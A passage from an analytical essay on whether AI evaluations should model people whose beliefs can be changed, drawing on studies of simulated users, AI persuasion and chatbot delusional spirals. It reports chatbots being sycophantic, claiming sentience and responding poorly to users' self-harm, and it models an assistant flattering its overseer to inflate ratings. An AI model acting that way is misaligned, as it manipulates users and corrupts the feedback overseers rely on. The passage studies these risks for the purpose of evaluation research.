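The simulated readers differed from people in three systematic ways. They chose neutral positions too often and mostly underestimated how many people held extreme views. They changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of the comments were almost unrelated to the participants' rankings. People disagreed with one another about which comment was most convincing, while each model tended to favour the same comments whichever participant it was simulating.

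The second difference could distort a manipulation test even when the average change is right. Suppose an AI's messages would move 40 of 100 simulated people by one point, and 20 of 100 real people by two points. The average change is 0.4 points in both groups. If the tester counts a change of two points as serious, the simulation would miss all 20 serious cases among the real people.

The third difference affects which tactics an AI would learn, because an AI that trains on simulated readers learns which arguments move those readers. If different arguments move real people, the test could report a tactic that wouldn't work on real people and miss one that would. Pohl and colleagues caution that they didn't test whether the models are more easily swayed by the comments they rank as convincing.

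All these results come from models that were given each participant's real starting opinion. When the models had to infer it from demographic details, personality scores and familiarity with the topic, all six produced an unrealistic spread of opinions. Their predictions of the second rating, based on these inferred opinions, differed significantly from the real ratings in every case. Removing the demographic and personality details while keeping the real starting opinion had no consistent effect. A description such as "a 45-year-old nurse who is agreeable and open to new ideas" therefore provides little of the information the simulation needs.

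This is a particular problem for tests of manipulation, which often need many steps before influence brings any benefit. Even if a simulation begins with people's real opinions, every later step starts from opinions the model has produced, so by the tenth step the model has already changed them nine times. Pohl and colleagues call this risk "simulation drift". They infer it from the models' dependence on real starting opinions, and did not compare a long simulation with a group of real people.

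A change in wording can also look like influence. Half of the participants saw each statement in a negated form, which had no significant effect on how much people changed their views. But Gemini 3 Flash's simulated readers lowered their support for a universal basic income by 0.54 points when the statement was in favour of one, and by 0.05 when it was against. People lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively. A tester who compared two assistants using differently worded questions could mistake the effect of the wording for a difference between the assistants.

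The comments in the experiment were public, so the models may have seen them and people's reactions to them in training, which would make the simulations look better than they are. Pohl and colleagues also chose topics that were not too closely tied to people's identities, and participants read other people's comments instead of talking to an AI that could adapt to them. The results don't show how well the models would simulate someone over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, or a change in what a person wants.

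### What evaluations of user simulators check

Researchers also evaluate how well simulated users stand in for the people who work with AI agents. These evaluations could show whether simulated users respond to influence as real people do, but the two examined here were designed to check other things.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested evaluations of simulated users. They took real sessions in which people worked with an agent on web apps, games and other products, and had a language model replay the user's part with a new agent. They then damaged the simulated user in ten ways and checked whether each evaluation gave the damaged version a lower score. Some damaged versions pursued a different goal, ignored constraints, stopped too early or switched language. Others approved broken work or favoured one agent over the rest.

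Three earlier sets of measures detected only five or six of the ten faults. Their combined scores were higher for groups of simulated users who approved broken work than for undamaged groups. Zhou and colleagues built a set that detects all ten. It checks whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as a reference ranking, whether they behave like real users as a group, and whether each one keeps the goals, constraints and persona of the person they represent.

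None of the ten faults concerns how beliefs or preferences change. In one, a simulated user favours an agent because of an instruction and gives inflated feedback, as a flattered overseer does. None of the three earlier sets detected this fault. But a test of influence would also have to establish whether the agent had caused the favouritism. Checking that a simulated user keeps the original goal can even penalise realistic behaviour. If an agent would have talked the real person out of a feature, it should be able to talk a faithfully simulated user out of it too, but a measure that compares goals with the original session could count this as an error.

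The method would transfer well. A tester could damage a simulated user so that nothing the agent says changes the user's beliefs, or so that every argument does, and check whether the evaluation's scores change. If they don't, a high score is not evidence that a simulated user is as persuadable as a real person.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users to be less cooperative than ordinary language models. They started from human conversations and added people's own reports of why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. They rewarded the simulator for 13 kinds of behaviour, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard, refusing to clarify a request or adding requirements late.

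These habits greatly affect measured performance. The same GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% with users simulated by three leading language models. Across levels of task difficulty, the average gap between success with simulated and real users was about 19 percentage points when GPT-5.5 simulated the user and 7 points when the larger MIMESIS model did.

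Phan and colleagues evaluated MIMESIS on four benchmarks, which cover general ability at playing people, similarity to real users in style and in how they share information, success rates in τ-bench, and whether a judge can tell simulated conversations from human ones. None of these compares a person's beliefs or preferences before and after talking to an agent. Two of the 13 behaviours used in one part of the training, shifting requirements and self-contradiction, may look like a change of mind. But the researchers assign each behaviour and reward the simulator for showing it, whether or not the agent did anything to cause it.

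After this training, Phan and colleagues freeze the simulator and use it to train agents. Its weights no longer change, but each message and private thought it generates still depends on the conversation, so an agent could in principle influence the simulated user. The human reports used in training may be a useful starting point for modelling such influence, because they record reactions that ordinary transcripts leave out.

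### Evidence from people

Experiments show that talking with an AI can change what real people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

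Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how quickly it responds and how much information it gives. When the researchers restricted an AI to human response times and message lengths, coached experts could match it. In the final experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

These results make it hard to defend a human model in which conversation never changes people's minds. But persuasion is not always manipulation, since an AI that persuades people by quickly supplying accurate, relevant facts may help them decide well. The experiments also measure how persuasive a system can be when persuasion is its task, so they don't show whether an assistant with another objective would start persuading people because doing so raised its reward.

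In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied a much smaller group over much longer periods. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had reported it. A language model labelled the messages using a set of 28 codes, such as delusional thinking by the user or a claim by the chatbot to be sentient. On a sample of 560 labels, the model matched the researchers' majority judgement 77.9% of the time.

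The chatbots showed sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in about 21%. After either side expressed romantic interest in a message, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It was more than 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient.

The logs show harmful exchanges that short experiments could not ethically produce. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of these cases. One participant died by suicide. But the figures on conversation length are correlations. Romantic messages from a chatbot may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply attached may receive more of these messages and also talk for longer.

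Researchers also can't tell from the logs how common these spirals are. The participants had come forward because of harm, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusions. Every participant expressed affection for the chatbot or romantic interest in it, but many people who come to no harm may do the same. To estimate the risk, researchers would need logs from a representative group of users.

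### Setting the numbers in a human model

Together, these studies could replace some of a designer's guesses with measurements.

| Evidence | What it could help to set | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pohl and colleagues | Starting opinions, and how often and how far people move after three comments | The effect of a long conversation with an AI |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | How an AI's effect compares with a person's, and how much speed and message length matter | Whether an AI would persuade people without being told to |
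| Moore and colleagues | How long harmful conversations last, and which messages tend to follow which | How much of the change the chatbot caused, and how common it is |

Before using a measurement to set a number in a model, a designer has to check that the two mean the same thing. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation of delusional spirals, $\pi$ is the probability that a chatbot picks or invents evidence to support the user's stated opinion. A designer shouldn't set $\pi$ to 0.7 just because more than 70% of the messages in the chat logs were sycophantic. Moore and colleagues' definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has said, which needn't involve any choice of evidence. The designer would have to label the logs again using the narrower definition of $\pi$.

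The duration of an effect matters as much as its size. Suppose flattery raises the overseer's rating of honest work from 0.6 to 0.9 in the next step, and a fraction $\lambda$ of the increase carries over to each later step. Over an unlimited horizon, the total gain is

$$0.3\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \cdots) = \frac{0.3}{1-\lambda}$$

The assistant gives up 0.6 by spending a step on flattery, so flattery produces a net gain only if $\lambda$ is greater than 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the assistant gains 0.5, which is less than it gave up. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it gains 3. An experiment that measures ratings only once, straight after the flattery, would find the same increase of 0.3 in both cases, so a designer couldn't use it to determine whether the incentive exists.

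Pohl and colleagues took the second rating straight after the comments, so their data can't be used to estimate $\lambda$. A donation records a single decision, and chat logs have no comparison group to show how people would have changed without the chatbot. To estimate how long changes last, researchers would have to assign people to different assistants and measure their beliefs and preferences repeatedly, including after the conversations ended.

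Whether people endorse a change on reflection is harder to measure. Asking them if they are happy with their new opinion isn't enough, because Bob was happy to be a conspiracy theorist. Researchers could record beforehand which changes people would welcome, tell them afterwards what the AI had done to persuade them, and ask again some weeks later if they are happy with the change. Even then, the answers might conflict, as natural Bob's and influenced Bob's do, and no measurement could determine which should count.

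### When a fixed human is the better model

Defenders of fixed models can argue that these missing numbers are a good reason to leave influence out. A simulation built on a bad guess about how people respond to influence may be more misleading than one that leaves influence out, because its results look like evidence about people. They also argue that fixed models make experiments repeatable and let researchers isolate one cause at a time.

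Repeatability is a reason to simulate people, but it doesn't require keeping them fixed, because a program can restart a simulated person who can be influenced just as easily.

A better argument for keeping simulated people fixed is that it helps isolate a cause. This is true of Sharma and colleagues' awkward customers, whose goals stay constant so that poor service isn't confused with a change of mind. It is also true when a fixed human serves as the control in a study of influence, as in Evans and Kasirzadeh's second definition.

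Outside such cases, a fixed human is adequate if realistic changes in people wouldn't alter which policy scores best. This is plausible for a short exchange about a lost parcel, but less so for an assistant that trains on months of user ratings. In the flattery example, if measurements showed that flattery never raised anyone's later ratings above 0.75, honest work would be the best policy over four steps with both real and fixed overseers. Over ten steps, the rating above which flattery beats honest work falls to about 0.67, so the same measurements would no longer justify using a fixed overseer.
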